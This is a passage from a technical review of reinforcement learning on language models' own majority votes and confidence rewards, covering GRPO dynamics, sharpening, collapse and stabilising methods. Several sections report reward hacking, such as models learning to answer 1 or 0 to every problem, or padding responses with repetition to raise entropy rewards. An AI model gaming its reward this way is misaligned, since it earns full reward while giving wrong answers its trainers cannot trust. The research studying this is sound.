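$$\Pr[\text{sampled majority} \ne \text{population majority}] \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of a right answer. With 64 rollouts and $\rho = 0.7$, the bound is 0.6%. At $\rho = 0.52$ it is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. In a vote of nine rollouts at $\rho = 0.52$, the less probable answer actually wins about 45% of the time. The reward then favours different answers in different rounds, and a few lucky votes can put the initially weaker answer ahead.

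*Co-RL* (2026) models this case without assuming that the same answer always wins. Let $C$ of $K$ rollouts be right, with only two possible answers. GRPO's normalisation gives a group's update a strength of $\sqrt{C(K-C)}/K$ in the direction of whichever answer won, so the average push towards the right answer has the sign of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}\!\left(C - \tfrac{K}{2}\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

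Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and each group has three rollouts. The right answer wins two to one in 29% of groups and loses two to one in 43%. In the other 28%, all three rollouts agree and the update is zero. The two kinds of split vote produce updates of equal size in opposite directions, so on average training moves towards the wrong answer. Once the right answer's probability exceeds one half, the average update favours it instead. A tie contributes nothing on average if the trainer breaks it at random.

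Averaging the reward over possible votes removes the need to assume that the majority answer stays the same. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that if training uses the expected majority-vote reward, and one output is initially more probable than any other, the policy converges to that output. Actual training uses sampled votes, so when the top two outputs are almost equally probable, the result describes the tendency, and a particular run may end differently. A change of majority comes from chance in the sampling, so it doesn't make the method better at finding the correct answer. Further training then strengthens the new majority answer just as it would have strengthened the old one.

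Once the majority answer has a large lead, GRPO is unlikely to reverse it. *JURY-RL* (2026) notes that as the majority's share grows, the advantages of rollouts that agree with it fall to zero, while the penalties on the others grow without limit. If seven of eight rollouts give a wrong answer and one gives the right answer, the wrong ones receive +0.38 each and the right one receives −2.65. In the example above, the right answer has a probability of about 0.03 after three full rounds. It would still appear in roughly a fifth of groups of eight, but almost always in the minority. When it doesn't appear and the group is unanimous, there is no update to restore its probability.

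### One prompt and many

The theorem treats each prompt as if it had its own parameters. A model trained on a thousand prompts would then settle on a separate majority answer for each, and many of those answers could be right. The theorem therefore does not explain how a model could come to give every prompt the same answer. Zhang and colleagues describe one example, answering "0" to all maths problems, as a way to exploit majority voting.

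A policy can earn the full agreement reward on every prompt by always answering "0", or by always giving each prompt's initial majority answer. If "0" starts as a rare answer to most prompts, rewarding agreement on each prompt separately would make it rarer. It can become the majority answer to those prompts only if training on some prompts changes the answers to others.

All prompts share the same weights, so training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others. Wilson and Huang find in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, with batches as large as trainers normally use, less than 1% of the shift in a model's output on a prompt comes from that prompt's own gradient. The single-prompt theorem therefore leaves out most of what changes an answer in ordinary training. The effects of other prompts can help or harm, and even training on wrong labels can raise accuracy on other problems.

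He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the rewards according to those initial votes, and made 1,024 updates. The average agreement reward reached 1, as the formula for a fixed reward predicts. Accuracy on three other sets of competition problems fell to zero, which the formula does not predict because it does not cover other prompts. Rewarding agreement may not be the only cause of the drop, since the rollouts also became increasingly outdated as the weights changed.

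### Entropy and certainty rewards

The closed-form optimum applies to any reward, including those based on the model's confidence. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening broadly, as any process that shifts a base model towards responses with a higher self-assigned reward, so the choice of reward determines which responses become more likely.

The closest parallel to majority voting is a reward equal to the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, $\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy. If the current policy is also the reference, the optimum is

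$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \frac{1}{\beta |y|}}$$

For one-token answers and $\beta = 1$, this squares each probability before rescaling. In the running example, the wrong majority answer rises from 0.50 to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98 over three rounds, while the right answer falls from 0.30 to 0.24, 0.11 and 0.02. The majority answer grows faster than under the agreement reward because the gap between the rewards widens as the leading answer gains probability. Longer responses slow this growth. For a 600-token response, the exponent is only 1.0017, so one round at the same $\beta$ changes little.

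Rewarding sequence probability creates a similar feedback loop. The more probable of two responses gets a higher reward, and the update widens the probability gap between them. He et al. sketch a proof that extends this to several confidence rewards, on the grounds that they all give higher rewards to more probable responses. However, token entropy does not always do so.

Suppose a two-token response begins with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, the next token has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after B, 0.99 and 0.01. The most probable response that begins with A has a probability of 0.54, against 0.40 for B. Yet the token-entropy reward is about −0.50 for A and −0.36 for B, because the next token is more predictable after B. If A and B lead to different answers, training can favour the minority answer. This is no more reliable than favouring the majority answer, since the minority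 answer may be wrong too.

Self-certainty also ranks B above A here. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) replaces the external reward in GRPO with self-certainty, partly because earlier work found it less biased towards long responses than entropy or perplexity. He and colleagues acknowledge that self-certainty needs a separate analysis, since a response can score high on it without being probable.

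The token-entropy and self-certainty rewards both make the model more decisive overall. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the expected token-entropy reward is the negative of the policy's average entropy, so raising the reward lowers the entropy. For self-certainty, it derives that entropy also falls in a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for entropy rewards to be informative. The base model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the given kind of problem. Lowering entropy does not create either condition.

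### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

He et al. tested how often training changes an answer rather than strengthening it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems for 100 epochs. They used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with eight rollouts per step. The reward was average log-probability, so the experiment tests sharpening in general, not the majority-vote theorem.

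They then checked whether the greedy answer was correct before and after training. In 22 of the 25 cases, correctness did not change, and training made the model more confident in the preference it started with, right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, and confidence rose in those cases too.

Whether a problem improved or got worse seemed to depend on the rollout with the highest reward. For the two problems that improved, that rollout was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong. For the problem that got worse, it alternated between right and wrong. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only three changes in one small model.

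Sharpening can change the model's greedy answer, because greedy decoding does not always find the most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A has two equally likely endings while B has only one. Each response that begins with A has a probability of 0.3, and the one that begins with B has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with A, but a reward for log-probability favours B when the responses are equally long. As training makes B more likely, the greedy answer eventually switches to B. An agreement reward would instead favour A if both of its endings gave the same answer, because that answer would have 60% of the votes.

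## Reward hacking and collapse in long training runs

A model that trains long enough on its own majority votes can end up giving the same answer to every problem. Sharpening alone does not explain this, because it strengthens whichever answer the model already preferred on each prompt. We need to track measured reward, true accuracy and output diversity to tell what is happening in a run.

| | Measured reward | True accuracy | Output diversity |
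|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Rises | Rises or falls | Falls within each prompt, but answers can still differ between prompts |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Stalls or falls | Can rise or fall |
| Collapse | Usually near its maximum, if the reward is self-derived | Falls and stays low | Often one final answer for all prompts |

Sharpening, reward hacking and collapse can overlap. Sharpening a wrong majority answer is already reward hacking on that prompt, and reward hacking can end in collapse. We can't distinguish the three by the measured reward, since it is rising or high in all of them. Diversity helps only if we compare answers between prompts. If all eight rollouts give 22 on the clock question and all eight give 7 on another, training may only have sharpened both answers. If the model answers 1 to every question, it has collapsed.

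### From parity with true labels to a constant answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the agreement reward. At each step, they sampled 32 rollouts for each of 16 problems. They updated the model with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others, and tested it on three held-out sets of competition problems.

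At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with true labels. On two of the training sets (12,000 problems from MATH and 919 older AIME problems), it peaked at essentially the same level as with true labels. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the base model's level and 75% of the level eventually reached with true labels. It then fell, while accuracy with true labels kept rising. The model also collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

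As accuracy on DAPO fell, the agreement reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped. After 1,200 steps the model answered 1 to every problem, with a few incoherent tokens around the answer. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5 (there are eight). Before training, the model started a step-by-step solution, but the collapsed model wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. The tokens around the answer were close to random, so anyone monitoring only token entropy would have seen diversity go up.

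A constant answer is optimal under the agreement reward, because the rollouts always agree. A model that reliably solves every problem gets the same reward, but on hard problems the constant answer is much easier to learn. Once every group is unanimous, only the KL penalty still pulls the model back towards the base model. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001 in these runs, so the reward gained by raising agreement from 60% to 100% could offset the penalty for up to 400 nats of divergence per response.

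Shafayat and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on DAPO, although it stayed stable on MATH. They also found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets. True labels for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to show when to stop training.

A model can still reason correctly after its final answers have collapsed. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. The paper includes two rollouts from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 g of sucrose. In the other, it correctly derives the maximum speed of a wheel as $\tau_0/k$, the driving torque divided by the friction coefficient. Both rollouts then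 give 0 as the final answer, and both receive a reward of 1.

The trainer compared only final answers, so the model could get full reward by changing only the last few tokens. Two examples are too few to show how often the reasoning stayed intact, but they show that a model can stop giving right answers even when it can still work them out.

### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

The agreement reward depends only on the final answer. Rewards based on token probabilities also depend on the rest of the text, which gives the model other ways to raise them. He et al. compared five self-derived rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training on DAPO and tuning the settings separately for each reward, and found three patterns of failure.

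Accuracy declined gradually with majority voting and self-certainty, but did not collapse within one pass through the data. Padding or trimming a response can't raise the voting reward unless it changes the answer. He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty, which measures distance from a uniform distribution at each token, sharpens the model less aggressively than maximising probability directly.

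But self-certainty did much worse in experiments by Rahman and colleagues, collapsing in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable on mathematics under majority voting, collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. Rahman and colleagues mostly used their training software's default settings, so tuning may explain some of the difference. Still, self-certainty can't be relied on to fail slowly.

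Sequence probability, which falls with every added token, made the model confident but its answers too brief.

Using token entropy or average log-probability as the reward led to repetition. Both are averages over the response, and a model can improve an average by adding tokens that are easy to predict. For example, if a 600-token response has an average entropy of 0.22 nats and the model then repeats itself for another 1,400 tokens at 0.01 nats each, the average drops to 0.073 nats, although the answer is no better. He et al. suggest that correcting sequence probability for length would reduce its bias towards short responses, but one correction they mention is average log-probability, which is one of the two rewards that led to repetition.

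They also varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They suspect a fundamental limit rather than a tuning problem. That is plausible for this model on this dataset, but other models and smaller datasets can behave differently.

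Models differ so much in how long they can train before collapsing that He and colleagues propose using this duration to choose which model to train. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Reward accuracy on a prompt is zero when all rollouts share the same wrong answer, so the measure marks a nearly complete collapse and does not show when accuracy peaked.

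Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with true labels. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, testing all seven took 1/5.6 as many tokens as training them all with true labels. Three collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. This is good evidence that the number of steps before collapse separates weak candidates from strong ones, but seven models are too few to show how well it ranks similar ones.

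He et al. also say the measure needs no true labels. Training doesn't need them, but measuring reward accuracy does. Someone without labels would need a substitute, such as checking whether different prompts have started to get the same answer.

### More problems, less stability

He and colleagues found that training with the agreement reward was less stable on larger training sets, though we might expect the opposite. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 and 128 problems, but reward hacking appeared with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did.

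The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest, so repetition can't be the cause of the collapse. Wrong votes alone aren't enough to cause it either. For another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes during training was right, yet accuracy on two other sets of competition problems had improved.

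Their explanation is that a model can memorise a few problems through small, local changes without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits the explanation, but the collapse could also have caused the larger divergence.

Shafayat and colleagues offer a slightly different reason. When they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the votes soon became nearly unanimous. The updates then faded before the model had learned to give the same answer to every problem. With a large dataset, the model keeps encountering problems on which its rollouts still disagree, so training keeps pushing it toward agreement.

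Collapse seems to depend on the model's initial confidence as well as the number of problems. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, and saw no collapse in three passes, whether they picked the easy problems by true accuracy or by agreement.

### How problems pull each other into collapse

Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism that involves both. In his model each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The policy answers + with probability $p$, and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. If the trainer samples three answers and rewards those in the majority, the average push on $z$ is

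$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when the model prefers + and negative when it prefers −, so a single problem sharpens towards its initial preference.

Now suppose that $N$ problems share a parameter $v$, so that $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. Here $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, $v$ could stand for any habit that affects all answers, such as a preference for a particular number. With step size $\eta$, the log-odds change on average at the rate

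$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

where $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all the problems. The first term is the problem's own sharpening. It gets slower as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term moves every problem in the same direction and does not shrink with $N$.

If half the problems lean towards + and the other half lean equally strongly towards −, the pushes cancel and $\langle F \rangle = 0$. But a small imbalance can grow. If the log-odds start at 0.5 and −0.5 and both shift by 0.1 towards +, the pushes become about +0.067 and −0.047. Their average is +0.010, which moves all the problems further towards +. This happens because the problems that leaned towards − now lean less strongly, so their pushes are weaker.

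This feedback works only while enough problems are undecided. If they all start equally confident, a shared shift grows as long as the probability of + on each problem is between 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks once the problems are more confident than that. The outcome is a race between the problems settling on their own answers and the shared shift growing large enough to flip half of them. More problems mean slower settling, which gives the shift more time. Ding derives a critical number of problems:

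$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random imbalance, $a$ is the initial strength of each preference in log-odds, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest value that $F$ can take. He tested four predictions in simulations with actual sampling and voting:

| Prediction | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| There is a sharp threshold in the number of problems | The probability of collapse went from 0 to 1 as $N$ grew about three- to fourfold |
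| The threshold falls roughly as $1/\lambda^2$ | The fitted exponent was −2.22 |
| Batch size matters little | A batch 16 times larger raised the threshold 2.2 times |
| Models that start confident enough never collapse | No answer flipped in 288 runs |

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. This threshold is only coincidentally close to the number of problems at which Qwen3-1.7B-Base began to collapse, because Ding chose $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model.

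The same equations can explain why fixed labels are safer than votes that change during training. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the base model's stored majority answers. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and accuracy was about the same. In the two-answer model, a fixed label pushes the policy towards that label on each problem with strength $p(1-p)$, even if the policy has started to prefer the other answer. After the same shift of 0.1, the average push is −0.006, so it opposes the shift. Fixed labels also make a constant answer less rewarding, because it earns a reward only where it matches the stored label.

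The earlier experiment by He and colleagues, in which accuracy fell to zero with fixed rewards, kept reusing one old batch of rollouts, while Shafayat and colleagues kept sampling new ones. The two results may therefore not contradict each other.

Ding tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. In one version, swapping the two groups always reversed the output, so a shift common to all inputs cancelled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Ding then added a shared bias to the same network. Once the bias affected the output about as strongly as a problem's own training did, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that a shared direction caused the collapse in this network. The ordinary version, which already had a shared direction, collapsed more often when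 it trained on more problems and when it started out less confident.

Predicting which runs would collapse was harder. Ding's best predictor, which used measurements of the network before training, was right about the majority outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The predictor ranked risky runs above safe ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but it underestimated the risk of collapse. One network began confident enough that it should have been safe under the theory, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Part of the reason is that the formula treats the coupling between problems as fixed, although it changes during training.

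Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is still unclear whether this mechanism explains the collapses on DAPO. It does fit the effect of dataset size there and the stability of the easiest third, where the model starts out more confident. It also fits the tendency of less certain base models to collapse sooner.

One remedy for answers all drifting the same way is to reward the model for keeping its answers balanced across each batch. In Ding's simulations this prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In all 24 runs with the Transformer, a large enough bonus for balance stopped the model from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had become confident in an arbitrary rule that divided the inputs evenly and had little to do with their sums. Checking only that the answers varied between prompts would have missed this failure.

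## When agreement alone is a good enough reward

Many training runs on majority votes stop long before they collapse, and some of them produce a much better model. The best-known example is the test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) of Zuo and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the questions of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
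| AMC (another mathematics competition) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Accuracy fell only on the one multiple-choice benchmark. Other models mostly improved too, though often by less. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024 and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, but Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024.

Training a model to agree with its own majority answers can make it more accurate than its initial majority vote. Wilson and Huang point out that before training, a vote of 64 rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems. After training, a single rollout was right 83.4% of the time. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, because a model that only learned to repeat its initial majority answers could not have exceeded 66.4%. Zuo and colleagues also trained the model on the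 true answers to the same problems, and accuracy rose along nearly the same curve.

Part of the gain may come from habits that help on every problem. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Zuo and colleagues capped responses at 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may have hit the cap on problems it could solve. A response that hits the cap has no final answer and can't match the majority, so the vote rewards finishing in time even when the majority answer is wrong. On the hardest level, the gain was only 17 points, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of prior knowledge.

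### Counting the correct rewards

At the start of the AIME run, 92% of the rewards were right although only 37% of the labels were, because the wrong answers were scattered. The table shows how the rewards lose this accuracy as more rollouts agree on a wrong answer. The other wrong answers are too varied for any of them to win the vote.

| Wrong majority | Right answer | Other wrong answers | Correct rewards | Advantage of wrong majority | Advantage of right answer |
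|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 64 | 2 | 58 | 91% | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 16 of 64 | 2 | 46 | 72% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 32 of 64 | 2 | 30 | 47% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 | 0 | 0% | +0.50 | −2.00 |

The last column shows a second benefit of scattered wrong answers. When the wrong majority is small, GRPO barely penalises the right answer, so it can still win a later vote.

In the AIME run, all rewards were correct on the 37% of problems with correct labels, so about 87% of rewards must have been correct on the other problems to give 92% overall. The wrong majority and the right answer together must therefore have made up only about 13% of the rollouts on these mislabeled problems, close to the first row.

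Still, 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was right in about 13% of its rollouts. A reward of 0 for every rollout would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Zuo and colleagues observe that weaker models can have more accurate rewards, but the always-zero reward would be perfectly accurate for a model that is never right. Scattered errors limit the harm from wrong labels, but they don't explain why the model improves. Improvement requires either some correct labels or training on one problem to affect the model's answers to another.

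Sharpening also gradually weakens this protection, because it makes rollouts agree more. In the AIME run, reward accuracy stayed above 75%. But Gupta and Joshi cite a run on a larger training set in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the agreement reward kept rising.

### How wrong votes can add up to a useful update

In October 2026, Wilson and Huang proposed an explanation that looks at the whole batch instead of single prompts. A trainer adds up the gradients from all the prompts in a batch and takes one step. Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be that sum with true labels and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the sum with majority labels. They differ only because of prompts with a wrong majority, and we can split the difference into two parts:

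$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the fraction of the true-label step that voting fails to deliver, which has much the same effect as a smaller step size. $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the true-label step, so it is the part that sends the model in a different direction. Its relative size $R = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{gold}}\|$ in a batch of $B$ prompts, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them with wrong labels, is given by

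$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $s_g$ is the typical length of one prompt's true-label gradient, and $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between different prompts' gradients, from 0 for no shared direction to 1 for the same direction. The quantities $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ are defined the same way for the misdirected part of each wrong label's error. If the true-label gradients share a direction, their sum eventually grows in proportion to $B$, whereas errors with no shared direction partly cancel, so their sum grows only as $\sqrt{B}$.

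For example, suppose half the labels are wrong, $s_e = s_g$, and $\rho_g = 0.02$. If the errors share no direction, $R$ is 0.62 with 16 prompts and 0.29 with 256, and it keeps falling as the batch grows. If the errors are as aligned as the true-label gradients, $R$ is 0.54 with 256 prompts and never drops below 0.5, however large the batch is.

Wilson and Huang tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a gradient for each response, then weighted the same gradients by either votes or true labels. Even two true-label updates from different prompts had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84 (1 means the same direction), so perfect agreement would be too strict a standard for votes. Vote-based updates agreed with true-label updates about as well as true-label updates agreed with each other. After correcting for the noise from sampling prompts, the estimated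 cosine between vote-based and true-label updates was between 0.997 and 1.013, where values above 1 are sampling error.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts. By a first-order estimate, the vote-based update still made a right answer more likely on 82% of them, almost entirely because of the other prompts in the batch.

Their most convincing test changed which rewards were wrong while keeping the error rate fixed. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random left the cosine at 1.01. Flipping the rewards of the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones instead lowered it to 0.29 at the same error rate, and to −0.13 when 31% of rewards were wrong. A trainer therefore can't judge a set of labels by its error rate alone, because the damage also depends on which responses are mislabeled.

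However, the comparison left out prompts on which every rollout was wrong. True labels produce no gradient there, but a vote still reinforces one wrong answer unless all the rollouts agree. Voting is least useful on these prompts, so leaving them out somewhat overstates how well it matches true labels.

It also covers single updates, not whole training runs. Wilson and Huang trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, once with votes and once with true labels. They tested 134 hard MATH-500 problems, nearly all absent from the training data. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them, and training with votes corrected it on 13, about three times as many as would change through resampling alone. Only 4.4% of the problems that started with a correct majority ended with a wrong one.

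Over all 500 problems, training on votes raised single-rollout accuracy by 23.7 points, and training on true labels raised it by 26.2. But training on votes raised the accuracy of a 64-rollout majority vote only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true labels raised it to 84.5%. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt an answer it could already reach by majority vote.

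Errors in the reward may do more harm in longer training. The errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03 compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they built up faster than unrelated errors would. A larger batch can't cancel errors that share a direction, such as a habit of answering 1 to every problem.

### Improvement from wrong labels alone

He and colleagues gave the idea a much harder test by training a model on 32 problems with wrong majorities. Its accuracy on other problems rose although almost none of the labels were right. Scattered errors can't explain the gain, because the team had chosen problems where a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. Fewer than 60% of the rewards on a problem could therefore be correct at the start, and the share of correct rewards fell as the rollouts converged. The model must have learned something that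 carried over to other problems, perhaps a habit such as finishing its answers.

In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time, using six problems where the rollout with the highest confidence reward was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. That result is weaker than it looks, because those two answers were probably easy to change. They had already changed to right when the model trained on those problems directly.

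Even random rewards can improve a model, which raises the question of how much the labels matter. Gupta and Joshi review experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true labels. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers call such rewards spurious and disagree about why they work. One explanation is that clipping, the limit GRPO places on how far an update can change a token's probability, happens to strengthen a style of reasoning in code that suits the Qwen model. Another, supported by gains in some models outside the Qwen family, is that strong models improve under almost any reward.

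The third explanation is contamination, meaning that the benchmark was in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination casts doubt on the jump from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, which Gupta and Joshi count among the contaminated benchmarks for this model.

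Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole effect. AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5-Math-7B was released, and the gains from random rewards largely disappeared there. Yet *What If Consensus Lies?* reports that ordinary majority-vote training raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 4.6% to 19.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's improvement on MATH-500 is also hard to attribute to memorization. Rewarding agreement seems to teach the model more than random rewards do, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and a fair estimate of the difference would require testing both rewards in the same setup.

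### Problems that get worse

A model's average accuracy can rise while it gets worse at many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each problem through training for three models. Pooling the results, they classed 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. The models could already solve another 44.5%, and training mainly made them more consistent on those problems.

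Results varied widely between models, which the pooled figures don't show. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B could reliably solve about three quarters of the problems at the start. We would expect this pattern from sharpening, since a stronger model has fewer wrong majority answers to reinforce.

Lin and colleagues describe an "extinction window" early in training, when right answers still compete with wrong ones. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none by the last third of training. The warning sign is the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rises while answers compete and falls once one dominates, often before accuracy drops. Measuring it requires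 no labels, but a low flip rate doesn't show whether the dominant answer is right.

The size of the damage is uncertain because the figures are inconsistent. Llama's degraded problems on MATH-500 lost 63 points of accuracy on average. Since these were 53.8% of all problems, and hardly any others were counted as improving, overall accuracy should have fallen by about 34 points. Yet the reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two results must come from different measurements, perhaps at different points in training. The labels also use different standards, since "learned" covers only problems the model could not solve before. If the model went from solving a problem 30% of the time to 90%, that problem would not count as learned.

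Wilson and Huang saw the opposite pattern, with more majority answers changing from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But they tested problems outside the training set, after 20 steps on varied prompts. Lin and colleagues tracked the problems the model was training on, and TTRL goes through these repeatedly, up to 80 times for AIME. Each pass pushes the model further towards its majority answer to a problem, and Wilson and Huang expect errors to accumulate when prompts repeat. Training on a small set of questions may therefore avoid a general collapse but still make the model certain of the wrong answer to some of them.

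### Stabilisers without outside evidence

Several methods try to make agreement a better reward using only the model's own output. The clock question, where five of eight rollouts answer 24 and two give the right answer, 22, shows what these methods can and can't fix.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority answer to a paraphrased question as the label for the original, and vice versa. A second version takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model, so that if the model suddenly starts making a new kind of error, the labels don't immediately reward it. The two methods beat other self-derived rewards by an average of 3.31%. With Qwen3-8B-Base, paraphrasing raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 89.8% with plain voting to 93.7%, but lowered it on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 15.1%.

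*Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) combines an answer's shares $p$ and $q$ under two wordings of a question with the harmonic mean, $2pq/(p+q)$, which favours answers that do well under both. Suppose a wrong answer has shares of 0.6 and 0.2, and the right answer has 0.35 both times. A pooled vote picks the wrong answer, by 0.40 to 0.35, while the harmonic mean picks the right one, by 0.35 to 0.30. This works if right answers are stable across wordings and wrong ones are not. But a reworded clock question still tempts a model to assume that the hands meet once an hour. If the votes split the same way under the new wording, the wrong answer, 24, scores 0.625 and the right answer, 22, scores 0.25.

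A trainer can also refuse to reward weak majorities. SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?*, rewards the top answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also gives *negative labels*, which penalise answers with less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was unusually uncertain while producing them. Such answers are almost always wrong, so penalising them is safer than rewarding a doubtful top answer.

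With 32 rollouts per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 2.6% under plain voting to 8.4%. Without the negative labels, accuracy was only 1.2%. On Minerva, a set of science problems, the model scored 2.1 points lower with SCRL than with plain voting, because its votes were so dispersed that SCRL often withheld the reward. SCRL changes little on the clock question, since the answer 24 has 62.5% of the votes and a lead of 37.5 points, so it passes both tests and gets the reward.

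Other methods change how votes count. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SCOPE, which gives more weight to rollouts whose reasoning steps the model was confident about. It also divides the rollouts into subgroups and picks a label for each, so several answers can earn a reward. The paper reports relative improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC. When Lin and colleagues compared SCOPE with plain voting on four benchmarks, it raised Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.6% but made little difference for Qwen2.5-7B (42.0% against 42.3%). On the clock question, one subgroup's label might be 22, but there would be no reason to trust it over another subgroup's 24.

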